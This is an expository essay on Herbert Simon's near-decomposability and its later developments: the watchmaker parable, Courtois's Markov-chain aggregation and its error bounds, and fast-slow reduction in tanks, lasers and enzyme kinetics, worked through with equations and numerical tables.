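A list of examples can't show that nearly decomposable systems are common, since someone else could list exceptions. Simon therefore proposes a mechanism. Suppose parts can form both strong and weak bonds, but each part can form only a limited number of strong ones. The parts will combine until they have "used up" their capacity for strong bonds. Only weak bonds can then connect the resulting groups.

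An oxygen atom, for example, can form two bonds. When two oxygen atoms join, each uses both of its bonds on the other. The molecule has none left, so oxygen stays a gas. A water molecule has no free covalent bonds either, but its electric charge is unevenly distributed, so it can interact weakly with other molecules and with dissolved salts. Simon sees a similar limit in people, who can carry on only one conversation at a time and cannot be friends with very many others.

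The limit produces separate groups only if the members of each group use up their bonds on one another. Each carbon atom in a diamond can form only four bonds, but it bonds to four different neighbours, which bond to others in turn, so the result is one strongly bonded crystal with no weak links inside. Simon covers this case by counting the bonds that remain after two parts join. Growth can continue without end if the pair can form as many outside bonds as a single part could, and must stop if it can form fewer. But this condition has to be checked for each kind of part, and Simon doesn't check it in the social case. People with only five close friends each could form closed circles of six, or a network that connects a whole country.

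Simon explains the importance of gravity in astronomy in the same way. Electrical forces are far stronger than gravity, but he says that small systems use them up, so large bodies have little net charge. The mechanism is actually different, because a charged particle does not run out of capacity to attract others. The effects of the positive and negative charges in a neutral body nearly cancel at a distance, whereas gravitational attractions all have the same sign, so they add up. The example also shows that weak links cannot always be left out, since gravity, the weakest force in it, holds the planets in their orbits.

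### The two watchmakers

Simon uses a parable to explain why complex things consist of subsystems. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build equally fine watches of 1,000 parts each, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

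Let $q$ be the chance of adding a part without an interruption, and let $S_k$ be the average number of steps needed to have $k$ parts in place. Each attempt to add part $k$ requires $S_{k-1}$ steps to assemble the earlier parts and one more step for the part itself. On average, $1/q$ attempts are necessary. Therefore

$$S_k = \frac{S_{k-1} + 1}{q}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad S_n = \frac{q^{-n} - 1}{1 - q}.$$

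With a 1 percent chance of interruption, $q$ is 0.99. Tempus then needs 2,316,257 steps per watch. Hora needs 10.57 steps for each of his 111 assemblies (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), or about 1,174 in total, which makes him almost 2,000 times as fast.

Simon's own answer was about 4,000. Saltzer, who gives this derivation and credits the method to Tom Leighton, finds the mistake in one of the three ratios that Simon multiplied. Simon compared the work lost per interruption, about 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora, but he needed to compare the work per finished assembly. In effect, he counted only about five and a half steps for each of Hora's subassemblies, although each takes ten even without interruptions.

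The factor of two does no damage to the argument, but the choice of 1 percent matters a great deal:

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus ÷ Hora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | about 1,970 |
| 2% | about 30 billion | 1,243 | about 24 million |

If interruptions are rare enough, Tempus is slightly faster, because he doesn't have to join subassemblies. Hora's method is faster only when an interruption is likely before 1,000 parts are in place.

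To apply the parable to evolution, Simon imagines parts drifting into a small volume at a constant rate. Before each new part arrives, there is a fixed chance that the collection will disperse, unless it has reached a stable form. No watchmaker is needed, because stable forms last longer. He calls these assumptions "not particularly realistic", but expects them to understate the advantage of hierarchy, because large unfinished collections are probably harder to keep together than small ones. He concludes that the time needed grows only with the number of levels, which is three for a watch of 1,000 parts. That requires subassemblies to form in many places at once, whereas Hora has to make all 111 himself.

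The result depends on an interruption destroying all of an unfinished assembly but none of a stable one. It does not require separate modules. Suppose Tempus redesigned his watch to be stable after every tenth part, but still added all 1,000 parts to a single growing piece. Each set of ten parts would take 10.57 steps on average, for a total of 1,057, and he would finish sooner than Hora without making any subassemblies. Simon can call this a hierarchy too, as he does with nylon, but then the word no longer implies that the finished object has distinct groups of parts.

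Even Hora's finished watch need not be nearly decomposable. Its subassemblies are stable on the bench, but in the watch their gears mesh, and if one wheel jams, all the hands stop. The parable explains why complex things may have stable parts, but not why those parts should interact weakly after they have joined. Simon made a separate evolutionary case for near decomposability in a 2002 paper.

Another example in the 1962 paper is closer to weak coupling. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations at random needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the average drops to about 500, because the correct setting of one dial doesn't depend on the others. If turning the second dial changed the correct setting of the first, the burglar would have to keep going back to reset the first. Simon uses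 the safe to explain how people solve problems, and says it is unclear whether the safe or the watch is the better model of biological evolution.

Simon is less careful about the step from hierarchy to weak coupling. He introduces near decomposability as a good approximation for "at least some kinds" of hierarchic systems, but in his summary a few pages later he attributes it to hierarchies in general. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of the paper, accepts the argument for hierarchy but finds near decomposability "a little optimistic". Cilliers argues that links that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way.

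Hierarchies can also arise for reasons unrelated to interruptions. Saltzer points to the names of computers on the internet, such as ginger.lcs.mit.edu. These names have levels because no single office could give every computer a unique name, so each office lets others assign the names below its own. If many hierarchies arose for reasons like this, how common they are is only weak evidence for the watchmaker argument.

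### An empty world

Simon also makes a broader claim that doesn't mention groups, which he calls the "empty world hypothesis". Under it, "most things are only weakly connected with most other things", and a tolerable description of reality needs only a tiny fraction of all possible interactions. He remarks that Old Mother Hubbard could say her cupboard was bare without listing everything that wasn't in it. In a building of 1,000 cubicles, stacked ten by ten by ten, only 2,700 of the 499,500 pairs of cubicles share a wall or floor, so a description of the heat flow can leave out more than 99 percent of the pairs.

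Simon calls the hypothesis a generalisation of near decomposability, and it does cover more cases. For example, a single row of 100 cubicles, with each neighbouring pair exchanging heat at rate 1 per minute, fits the hypothesis because almost all pairs have no link. But the cubicles don't form groups, because every link is equally strong. There is also no wide spectral gap, since the slowest decay rates are in the proportions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

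We can still summarise the row well by dividing it into ten stretches of ten cubicles and keeping only the mean temperature of each stretch. A stretch on its own has a relaxation time of about ten minutes, whereas the whole row has one of about 17 hours. If we let neighbouring means exchange heat, and account for the ten-cubicle distance between the middles of adjacent stretches, the predicted slowest rate is within 1 percent of the true one. The summary works wherever we draw the boundaries between stretches, because heat travels only from neighbour to neighbour and so takes a long time to cross the row.

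Simon comes close to this explanation in a remark about space. Biologists find the parts of a cell by looking, while he proposed to find social groups by recording who interacts with whom. He reconciles the two methods by defining hierarchy in terms of the strength of interaction and adding that, in most physical and biological systems, things that interact strongly are also close together. Nerves and telephone wires are exceptions because they allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances. The more a system relies on such channels, the less its structure depends on physical proximity.

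These passages are the closest the paper comes to arguing from *locality*, the premise that only a part's neighbours influence it directly, so that influence from farther away must pass through whatever lies between. But Simon uses closeness only to recognise groups. The 1961 theorem doesn't use closeness at all, since we could move the cubicles anywhere in the building without changing the temperatures, as long as the rates of exchange stayed the same. The empty world hypothesis also allows weak direct links between distant things, which locality rules out.

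Simon's exceptions show the difference. A telephone call connects two people in different cities more strongly than either is connected to a stranger next door, so distance is a poor guide to who interacts with whom. But the call still passes through every stretch of the wire between them, and someone who taps the wire anywhere along the way can hear all of it.

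## 1963 to 1996: how large is the error?

The 1961 theorem applies only when a system's links are weak enough, and no single value of ε is small enough for every system. An engineer analysing a particular machine cannot weaken its links to make the theorem apply. Over the next three decades, researchers extended the theorem to other kinds of systems and worked out how large its prediction errors can be.

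### One-way links and nonlinear prices

Fisher and Ando wanted to justify "other things equal" reasoning even where one group strongly influences another, as long as there is little influence in return. For example, a large country's economy may strongly affect a small neighbour's but be hardly affected by it. One of their own examples is a set of arms races in which countries in one race may respond strongly to the weapons of countries in another. In the short run, an analyst can ignore the weak feedback. In the long run, one index per group is enough to represent its effect. Ando and Fisher (1963), *Near-Decomposability, Partition and Aggregation, and the Relevance of Stability Discussions*, gives the detailed proof.

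This relaxes what *ceteris paribus* requires. The conditions that an economist holds fixed may affect the market under study to any degree, as long as the market has little effect on them.

These results were for linear systems. *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963) gives similar results for one class of nonlinear systems, in which each product's price depends on earlier prices of its inputs. When one input becomes more expensive, a firm can use less of it, so its costs are not a fixed weighted sum of input prices. But under constant returns to scale, doubling every input price still doubles the cost. Fisher showed that the long-run behaviour of such prices resembles that of a linear system with the same pattern of strong and weak links. Many nonlinear systems lack this proportionality, so the result may not hold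 for them.

### Courtois's procedure on four states

Pierre-Jacques Courtois studied computers, which engineers often model as Markov chains. He turned the theorem into a procedure for estimating a chain's stationary distribution, and in 1975 he analysed the procedure's error. Take a chain with four states in two blocks:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.59 & 0.40 & 0.01 & 0 \\ 0.30 & 0.70 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.02 & 0.49 & 0.49 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.50 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}$$

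The only links between the blocks are a 1 percent chance of moving from state 1 to state 3 and a 2 percent chance of moving from state 3 to state 2. The coupling of a Markov chain is usually the largest probability, taken over all starting states, of leaving the current block in one step, which is 0.02 here.

*Close each block.* Within the first block, the row for state 1 adds up to only 0.99, because 0.01 leaks out. Add this leak to the diagonal, as if the chain stayed in state 1 instead of leaving. Do the same for state 3:

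$$Q_1^* = \begin{pmatrix} 0.60 & 0.40 \\ 0.30 & 0.70 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_2^* = \begin{pmatrix} 0.51 & 0.49 \\ 0.50 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

We solve each block alone. In the first block, moves in the two directions balance when $0.40\,v_1 = 0.30\,v_2$, so the proportions are $v_1 = 0.429$ and $v_2 = 0.571$. In the second block, $0.49\,v_3 = 0.50\,v_4$ gives $v_3 = 0.505$ and $v_4 = 0.495$.

In the chain between the blocks, the chance of leaving the first block is 0.429 × 0.01 = 0.0043 per step, and the chance of leaving the second is 0.505 × 0.02 = 0.0101. The flows between the blocks balance when the first block has probability 0.702 and the second has probability 0.298.

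*Rebuild the detail* by multiplying each block's probability by the proportions inside it.

| State | Estimate | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| 2 | 0.401 | 0.407 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 0.147 | 0.146 |

The largest error is 0.006, in state 2. The procedure saves no work with four states, but it would with 10,000 states in 100 blocks of 100. The work of directly solving a set of equations grows with the cube of their number, so solving 101 sets of 100 equations takes roughly a ten-thousandth of the work of solving all 10,000 at once.

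The error in this example arises because the chain always leaves the first block from state 1 but returns through state 2. Adding the leak to the diagonal treats the chain as if it returned to state 1, so the estimate for state 1 is too high relative to state 2. Adding the 0.01 to the probability of moving from state 1 to state 2 instead makes the whole estimate exact. The second block needs no correction because the chain both leaves and enters it at state 3.

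Aldhaheri (1994) points out in *Aggregation/Disaggregation Methods for Computing the Stationary Distribution of Markov Chains* that there are infinitely many ways to close a block. Finding the exactly right one requires knowing where a chain that leaves the block comes back in. That depends on all the other blocks, and computing it may take nearly as much work as solving the full chain.

### From ε to ε²

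The error of the basic procedure is *of order ε*, meaning that for weak enough coupling it is at most some constant times ε. In the example, if we reduce both leaks to a tenth and have the chain stay in its current state instead, the error in state 2 falls from 0.006 to 0.0006. The constant differs from system to system. Courtois related it to each block's conditioning, which is how sensitive its eigenvalues and eigenvectors are to small changes, and to its indecomposability, which is how far it is from splitting into smaller blocks. He also showed how to use the blocks' eigenvalues and eigenvectors to compute estimates with an error of order ε², so that a tenfold reduction in coupling reduces the error about a hundredfold.

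Repeating the calculation also improves the estimate. Stewart, Stewart and McAllister (1984), in *A Two-Stage Iteration for Solving Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, use the current estimate to calculate how much probability enters each state from other blocks. They solve each block again with this inflow and then recalculate the balance between blocks. Each round reduces the error by a factor of order ε, so the method converges faster when the coupling is weaker. In the four-state chain, one round gives the exact answer because probability enters each block through only one state.

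The proof that the method converges assumes that the coupling is weak enough and the starting estimate is good enough. Aldhaheri compared four methods of this general kind, including a new one, and the three older ones failed to converge in some cases.

A user who wants a guarantee can instead compute limits that are certain to contain the true value. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, start from the fact that blocks can be merged without error if all states in a block have the same total probability of moving to each other block. In a nearly decomposable chain these totals are all small, so the differences between them are small too, though they may be large in proportion. In the four-state chain, state 1 leaks 1 percent per step, state 3 leaks 2 percent, and states 2 and 4 leak nothing. If we know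 only that the first block leaks between 0 and 1 percent per step and the second between 0 and 2 percent, the first block's long-run share could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Dayar and Stewart warn that their limits will generally not be tight.

### A block that settles too slowly

Now change only the inside of the first block, so that the chain moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.004 instead of 0.40, and back with probability 0.003 instead of 0.30:

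$$\text{row 1: } (0.986,\ 0.004,\ 0.01,\ 0), \qquad \text{row 2: } (0.003,\ 0.997,\ 0,\ 0).$$

The links between blocks are as weak as before. The closed block still settles at 0.429 and 0.571, so the procedure gives the same estimate. But the exact distribution is now (0.150, 0.701, 0.075, 0.074), so the estimate for state 2 is 30 percentage points too low.

The chain no longer stays in the block long enough to reach those proportions. It enters at state 2 and waits there for 333 steps on average before moving to state 1. From state 1 it is more likely to leave the block than to return to state 2, by 0.01 to 0.004. If $a$ is the probability of moving from state 1 to state 2, $b$ the probability of moving back, and $\ell$ the leak from state 1, then

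$$\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1} = \frac{a + \ell}{b}, \qquad \text{whereas the procedure assumes} \qquad \frac{v_2}{v_1} = \frac{a}{b}.$$

The true ratio exceeds the estimated one by a fraction $\ell/a$, which is 2.5 percent in the original chain and 250 percent in the slow one, although $\ell$ is 0.01 in both. The error depends on how weak the outside links are compared with the speed at which the block settles. The second eigenvalue of the closed block, which is closer to 1 when the block settles more slowly, is 0.3 in the original block and 0.993 in the slow one.

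Stewart and colleagues therefore require that, as ε shrinks, every eigenvalue of a block except the largest stay at least a fixed distance from 1. They also require that no block's long-run probability approach zero, and that the blocks not form larger clusters with far weaker links between them. Algorithms have become faster in the decades since, but Kalantzis, Squillante and Wu (2025), in *On Mixed-Precision Iterative Methods and Analysis for Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Processes*, still assume that each block has only one eigenvalue close to 1.

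### Errors in the weak links themselves

The calculations so far take the probabilities in the matrix as known. In practice someone has to measure them, and rare events are hard to measure. Suppose the true chance of moving from state 1 to state 3 in the original chain is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, and the chance of staying in state 1 is one percentage point lower. The first block's exact share then falls from 70.5 to 54.8 percent. If we instead raise the chance of moving from state 1 to state 2 by one percentage point, the share rises only to 70.8 percent.

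Stewart (1990), in *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, concluded that such chains are quite sensitive to errors in their transition probabilities, though the resulting change in the long-run distribution is not arbitrary. This sensitivity may matter more to a forecaster than the error of Courtois's procedure, which was at most 0.6 percentage points in the same example. An analyst is also most tempted to be careless when measuring weak links.

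### Why computers suited the method

A model of a busy computer can have too many states to solve directly. If a state records how many of 50 programs are using or waiting for each of ten devices, there are more than 12 billion states. But the devices don't all interact equally often. In the typical case, described in lecture notes by Pattipati (2018), programs move between the processor and the input and output devices much more often than they go back to a user's terminal.

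In 1971 Courtois applied this separation to a hypothetical time-sharing computer, in which several users' programs share one processor. The computer divides programs into pages and moves the pages between a small fast memory and a larger slow one. Page transfers are far more frequent than new requests from users. Courtois first held the number of active programs fixed, let the page traffic settle, and calculated how efficiently the processor worked. He then let the number of programs change as requests arrived and finished, using the efficiency he had calculated for each number of programs.

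With more programs in memory, each has less space and must fetch missing pages more often. Beyond some point the computer spends most of its time moving pages, a condition called *thrashing*. Courtois's analysis showed that the computer could be stable, so that a temporary backlog of requests clears, or unstable, so that the backlog makes the processor less efficient and therefore grows further. He also found a critical load at which the average response time goes from growing less than proportionally with the load to growing more than proportionally. The slow model of users' requests could reproduce this behavior because it took the processor's efficiency from the fast model of page traffic.

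Courtois saw a connection with software design. Edsger Dijkstra had proposed building an operating system in levels of abstraction, so that programmers working on one level could ignore the details of those below. Courtois conjectured that the conditions for combining devices into one aggregate are, in many cases, the same as those for choosing the levels. If so, a designer could use measurements of how often the devices interact to decide the order of the levels. He also thought designers could then evaluate the system level by level as they built it.

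Kalantzis and colleagues likewise attribute the near decomposability of many computer systems to their modular design. Their 2025 method does the computationally heavy calculations for each block with fewer digits and then corrects the result, and they report that it is orders of magnitude faster than the best existing methods. Engineers can build nearly decomposable systems, which explains why this kind of method has been useful in the field for half a century, but this is not evidence that such systems occur in nature.

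### Commonsense summaries

In *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* (1988), Iwasaki and Bhandari argued that people use the same kind of aggregation in everyday reasoning. An electrical engineer may treat a bank of capacitors as holding one total charge if good conductors connect the capacitors within the bank and a large resistor separates it from the next bank. The engineer assumes the charge spreads through each bank instantly and calculates only the slow flow between banks. Iwasaki and Bhandari wanted artificial intelligence programs to simplify models in this way. Some earlier programs had treated fast processes as finished and slow ones as constant, but they needed a separate model for each timescale. Aggregation could generate the simpler models from one detailed model.

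Iwasaki and Bhandari extended the procedure beyond Markov chains to other stable linear systems. Their example has four species in two strongly linked pairs, with interactions of at most 0.003 between the pairs. Disturbances inside the pairs fade at rates of about 50 and 47, and the pairs' totals then decline at rates of 0.57 and 2.6. The first pair settles at 32 percent of one species and 68 percent of the other, so its total is enough to estimate both populations. The example is crude as ecology because the rate at which predators meet prey normally depends on the product of the two populations, which is not linear.

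Iwasaki and Bhandari's treatment of slow groups is more useful. They give a group with two slow patterns two aggregate variables instead of one. In the slow four-state chain above, this means keeping states 1 and 2 separate while still merging states 3 and 4, which happens to give the exact answer. The extra variable makes the summary larger. They left the size of the error in their more general procedure to future work. They argued that rough knowledge of which links are strong and which processes are fast is often enough to choose the groups, but the user cannot determine from this alone how accurate the summary will be.

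Hartfiel called his 1996 proof of the original theorem "qualitative", so estimating the error in a given chain still requires an analysis like Courtois's. The first four-state chain follows the sequence that Hartfiel proved. The two rows within each block of $Q^t$ agree to within about one percentage point after five steps, but all four agree this closely only after about 300.

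## 1952 to 2015: fast variables that follow slow ones

All the error estimates so far assume groups with weak links. Mathematicians, chemists and physicists also developed a method that replaces many variables with a few and works without such groups, as long as some variables change much faster than others. The fast variables soon settle to values that depend on the slow ones and then follow them, so the slow variables are enough to describe the system. *Adiabatic elimination* means replacing a fast variable with the value it settles to for the current values of the slow ones.

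### A pump that lags behind

Let $x$ be the height of the water in a tank above its target level, in centimetres. A pump lowers the level at $y$ centimetres per minute, or raises it if $y$ is negative. A controller keeps adjusting the pump towards $y = x$, but with a lag of about ε minutes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \varepsilon\,\frac{dy}{dt} = x - y.$$

If ε is small, the pump catches up with the level almost at once. Setting $y = x$ eliminates $y$ and leaves $dx/dt = -x$, so the level approaches its target at a rate of 1 per minute.

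This is slightly too slow. The pump runs at the speed that was right about ε minutes ago, when the level was higher by a factor of about $1 + \varepsilon$. A better approximation is therefore $y = (1+\varepsilon)x$, which gives a decay rate of $1 + \varepsilon$.

To find the exact rates, suppose that $x$ and $y$ both decay at rate $r$. The first equation then gives $y = rx$, and the second becomes

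$$\varepsilon r^2 - r + 1 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4\varepsilon}}{2\varepsilon}.$$

| Lag ε | Rate from $y = x$ | Rate with correction | Exact slow rate | Exact fast rate | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.010 | 98.99 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.127 | 8.87 | 7.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.382 | 3.62 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the level starts 10 centimetres too high with the pump off. After 18 seconds the pump has caught up, with $y$ at 8.3 and $x$ at 8.1. After one minute the level is 3.71 centimetres too high, and the model with $y = x$ predicts 3.68. After three minutes the true value is 0.39 and the prediction is 0.50, an error of about a millimetre, which is more than a quarter of the true value.

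Above ε = 0.25 the formula contains the square root of a negative number, so the rates are complex and the system oscillates. The pump is still removing water when the level reaches its target, and later has to put some back. At ε = 1, the level swings around the target with a period of about seven minutes, and the swings of both variables shrink at the same rate of 0.5 per minute. There is no longer a slow variable, so predicting the level also requires knowing the speed of the pump.

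The tank and the pump are not weakly linked groups, because the level affects the pump as strongly as the pump's own speed does. Only the pump's effect on the level is weak, as in the systems with one-way links that Fisher and Ando studied.

### Tikhonov and Fenichel

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov proved in 1952 that the same reduction works for a large class of nonlinear systems, and I. S. Gradshteyn independently proved a similar result. The lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* give a version with explicit conditions. When the slow variables are held fixed at any value, the fast ones must have a resting state and return to it after a small disturbance. The rate of return must never fall below some minimum, which is the same for all values of the slow variables. The equations must be smooth, and the fast variables must start close enough to their resting state.

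Then, for small enough ε, the fast variables come within order ε of their resting state in a time of order $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$. They stay that close for as long as these conditions hold. The slow variables follow the reduced equation with an error of order ε, but the bound on this error grows exponentially with time, so it is useful only for a limited period.

In the tank, the resting states form the line $y = x$. The true system doesn't stay on this line, because the pump lags. In 1979 Neil Fenichel showed that there is usually a *slow manifold* close by, a set of states that the system, once there, can leave only at the edges. At ε = 0.1 the slow manifold of the tank is the line $y = 1.127x$. *Slow Invariant Manifolds of Slow-Fast Dynamical Systems* (2020) explains that the manifold is called slow because the speed along it is only of order ε, measured on the time scale of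 the fast variables.

Fenichel's theorem, as stated in *Computational singular perturbation method for nonstandard slow-fast systems* (2019), requires the set of resting states to be compact, which here means that it is bounded and includes its edges. The set must also be *normally hyperbolic*, which means that every disturbance away from it grows or shrinks at a rate that stays away from zero. Because the theorem allows growth as well as decay, a slow manifold can repel nearby states, but it is useful as a summary only if it attracts them.

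An analyst can approximate the slow manifold more closely by adding corrections in powers of ε. For the tank, the ratio of $y$ to $x$ is $1 + \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2 + 5\varepsilon^3 + \dots$, which converges up to ε = 0.25. In most systems, the series diverges. In an example from the lecture notes, stopping after about $1/\varepsilon$ terms works best and leaves an error of order $e^{-1/\varepsilon}$. With ε = 0.1, this means about ten terms and an error of order 0.00005.

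### Haken's lasers

The German physicist Hermann Haken called adiabatic elimination the "slaving principle", because slow variables "enslave" fast ones. Kelso et al. (1992) trace the concept to his publications of 1975 and 1977. Haken had studied lasers, which, according to *Self-organisation of complex dynamical systems*, contain more than $10^{18}$ active atoms between two mirrors. When enough atoms are excited, light that bounces between the mirrors stimulates other atoms to emit light of the same wavelength in the same direction. The strength of the resulting light wave then largely determines what the atoms do. Haken called such a variable an *order parameter*.

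Nobody could divide these atoms into weakly linked groups, because they all interact with the same light. The light has the same effect as the metal duct in the earlier building example.

Haken's simplest model has a slow variable $q_1$ and a fast one $q_2$:

$$\frac{dq_1}{dt} = -\gamma_1 q_1 - \alpha q_1 q_2, \qquad \frac{dq_2}{dt} = -\gamma_2 q_2 + \beta q_1^2.$$

If $\gamma_2$ is positive and much larger than the size of $\gamma_1$, then $q_2$ quickly settles at $\beta q_1^2/\gamma_2$. Substituting this value leaves one equation:

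$$\frac{dq_1}{dt} = -\gamma_1 q_1 - \frac{\alpha\beta}{\gamma_2}\,q_1^3.$$

With α and β positive, $q_1$ decays to zero as long as $\gamma_1$ is positive. When $\gamma_1$ turns negative, $q_1$ grows until the cubic term stops it, just as laser light appears when the energy supply passes a threshold. Because $\gamma_1$ is zero at the threshold, $q_1$ changes very slowly near it, however strongly the two variables interact. The separation of speeds comes from the system being close to an instability.

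Physicists still rely on this effect. *Nonlocal Quantum Phase Transitions* (2026) describes a system near a critical point, where one decay rate vanishes and another does not. Random noise keeps the fast variables moving, but their probability distribution settles to a form that depends only on the slow ones. Similarly, in the Ando–Simon theorem, a group of states settles to fixed proportions while its total drifts.

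Away from a threshold, the modeler has to check how fast each variable changes. *The coordinated development of manufacturing industry and logistics industry* applies Haken's model to two industries along the Yangtze and requires $\gamma_1$ to be at least ten times smaller than $\gamma_2$. The factor of ten is a rule of thumb. In the tank, a ratio of about eight between the rates left an error of 11 percent in the simplest model.

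Fast variables must also fade instead of oscillating. *Emulating the local Kuramoto model with an injection-locked photonic crystal laser array* (2020) eliminates the light field in an unpowered cavity between lasers and repeats Haken's condition that oscillation be negligible compared with decay. Lasting vibrations, like those in Simon's 1962 paper, require a different method, which *On the Concept of Dynamical Reduction* (2019) calls *averaging*.

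### Scarce enzymes

Chemists use adiabatic elimination under the name *quasi-steady-state approximation*. In the standard example, an enzyme binds a substrate to form a complex, which either falls apart again or releases a product. Let $s$ be the concentration of free substrate, $c$ that of the complex and $e_0$ the total amount of enzyme. The constants $k_1$, $k_{-1}$ and $k_2$ set the speeds of binding, falling apart and release:

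$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -k_1(e_0 - c)s + k_{-1}c, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = k_1(e_0 - c)s - (k_{-1} + k_2)c.$$

If the complex settles quickly, we can set $dc/dt$ to zero, solve for $c$ and substitute the result:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\frac{k_2 e_0 s}{K_M + s}, \qquad K_M = \frac{k_{-1} + k_2}{k_1}.$$

In *Accuracy versus Predominance* (2025), Srivastava, Eilertsen and colleagues derived limits on the formula's error. After a brief initial period, the formula never underestimates how fast the substrate disappears, and it overestimates the rate by at most the fraction $K_M e_0/(K_M + s)^2$, which is never more than $e_0/K_M$. The formula is therefore accurate if the enzyme concentration is small compared with $K_M$.

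If $k_1 = k_{-1} = k_2 = 1$, then $K_M = 2$. Near the end of the reaction, when little substrate remains, the equations are almost linear, so the exact slow rate is easy to calculate.

| Enzyme $e_0$ | $e_0/K_M$ | Predicted rate | Exact rate | Prediction too fast by | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0950 | 5% | 10% |
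| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.838 | 258% | 300% |

The first two exact rates match those of the four-cubicle building at couplings of 0.01 and 0.1, because with these constants both systems obey the same quadratic equation for $r$, with $e_0/K_M$ in place of ε. But the slowness has different causes. The building is slow because a thick wall separates the rooms. In the reaction, enzyme and substrate bind as readily as ever, and the substrate disappears slowly because there is so little enzyme.

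A wide spectral gap shows that a good slow summary exists, but it does not identify that summary or guarantee that the formula works. Srivastava and colleagues mention the case where $e_0$ equals $K_M$ but the complex separates back into enzyme and substrate much more often than it releases product. With $k_1 = 1$, $k_{-1} = 0.99$, $k_2 = 0.01$ and $e_0 = 1$, the rates near the end of the reaction are about 0.005 and 1.995, so the gap is about 400. The formula predicts a slow rate of 0.01, twice the true one. At that stage half of the remaining substrate is bound in the complex, and as free substrate disappears, the complex replaces part of it. The natural slow variable is total substrate, free and bound, which changes only when product forms.

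Srivastava and colleagues also examined an alternative formula, derived for slow product release. In this example it gives 0.00503, and the exact rate is 0.00501. The alternative can be more accurate than the standard formula even when $e_0/K_M$ is small, so they recommend a stricter test for using the standard one. The test requires $e_0$ to be small compared with $k_2/k_1$, which is less than $K_M$ whenever the complex can split back into enzyme and substrate.

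The standard formula can also be accurate for only part of a reaction. With $e_0 = 6$ and $K_M = 2$, once the complex has settled, the formula's error is at most 0.3 percent while the substrate concentration is 58, but it reaches 258 percent as the substrate runs out.

### Where the slow manifold ends

Tikhonov's theorem stops applying if the slow variables move to values where the fast ones have no stable resting state. The lecture notes illustrate this with van der Pol's equation, which we can get from the tank by changing only the controller:

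$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \varepsilon\,\frac{dy}{dt} = x + y - \frac{y^3}{3}.$$

For levels between −2/3 and 2/3, the pump now has two stable resting speeds, one for removing water and one for adding it. While it removes water, the level falls and the pump gradually slows, until at $x = -2/3$ its speed is 1 and this resting state disappears. The speed then jumps to about −2, and the pump starts adding water. The level rises until $x = 2/3$, where the speed jumps back to about 2 and the cycle starts again.

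The level alone is no longer an adequate summary, however small ε is. At $x = 0$ the pump speed can be about 1.73 or −1.73, so someone who knows only the level can't tell whether it is rising or falling. They also need to know which of the two resting states the pump is following, and during a jump even that is not enough.

A resting state can also become unstable without disappearing. In another example from the notes, this happens when a slowly rising variable passes zero. A system that starts with this variable at −0.5 stays near the resting state until the variable is close to +0.5, long after the state has become unstable. In a slightly modified example, the delay cannot exceed 1, however early the system starts. This limit comes from exponentially small terms, which do not appear in any series in powers of ε.

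### Simon's building as a fast-slow problem

Weak links between groups that settle fast produce separate speeds, so adiabatic elimination also works on nearly decomposable systems. It can even improve the Ando–Simon prediction. In the four-cubicle building, suppose the second room is the mirror image of the first, as warm as the first is cold. Let $m$ be the first room's mean temperature relative to the whole building, and let $d$ be how far cubicle 1 is above that mean. Then

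$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\varepsilon(m - d), \qquad \frac{dd}{dt} = -2d + \varepsilon(m - d).$$

Ando and Simon in effect set $d$ to zero, which gives a slow rate of ε. Setting $dd/dt$ to zero instead gives $d = \varepsilon m/(2 + \varepsilon)$ and a slow rate of $2\varepsilon/(2+\varepsilon)$. At ε = 0.1, the slow rate becomes 0.0952, and the error falls from 5 percent to 0.2 percent. The room still has one summary variable, but the model now includes the slight unevenness inside it.

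*A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (Bousquet and Slotine, 2015) uses this approach to obtain explicit bounds for nonlinear systems. Its example is a building with two floors and two rooms on each floor. Rooms on the same floor exchange heat quickly, and the links between floors are weaker by a factor ε. The heat flow need not be proportional to the temperature difference. The fast variables are the temperature differences between rooms on the same floor, and the slow variable is the temperature difference between the floors.

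They require the fast variables to be *contracting*, which means that two copies with different starting temperatures approach each other exponentially, whatever the slow variable does. The reduced model of the floors must be contracting too. If $\beta_f$ and $\beta_g$ are the rates at which the fast and slow parts contract, the bounds hold in the simplest case for every ε below

$$\varepsilon_c = \frac{\beta_f}{a + bc/\beta_g}.$$

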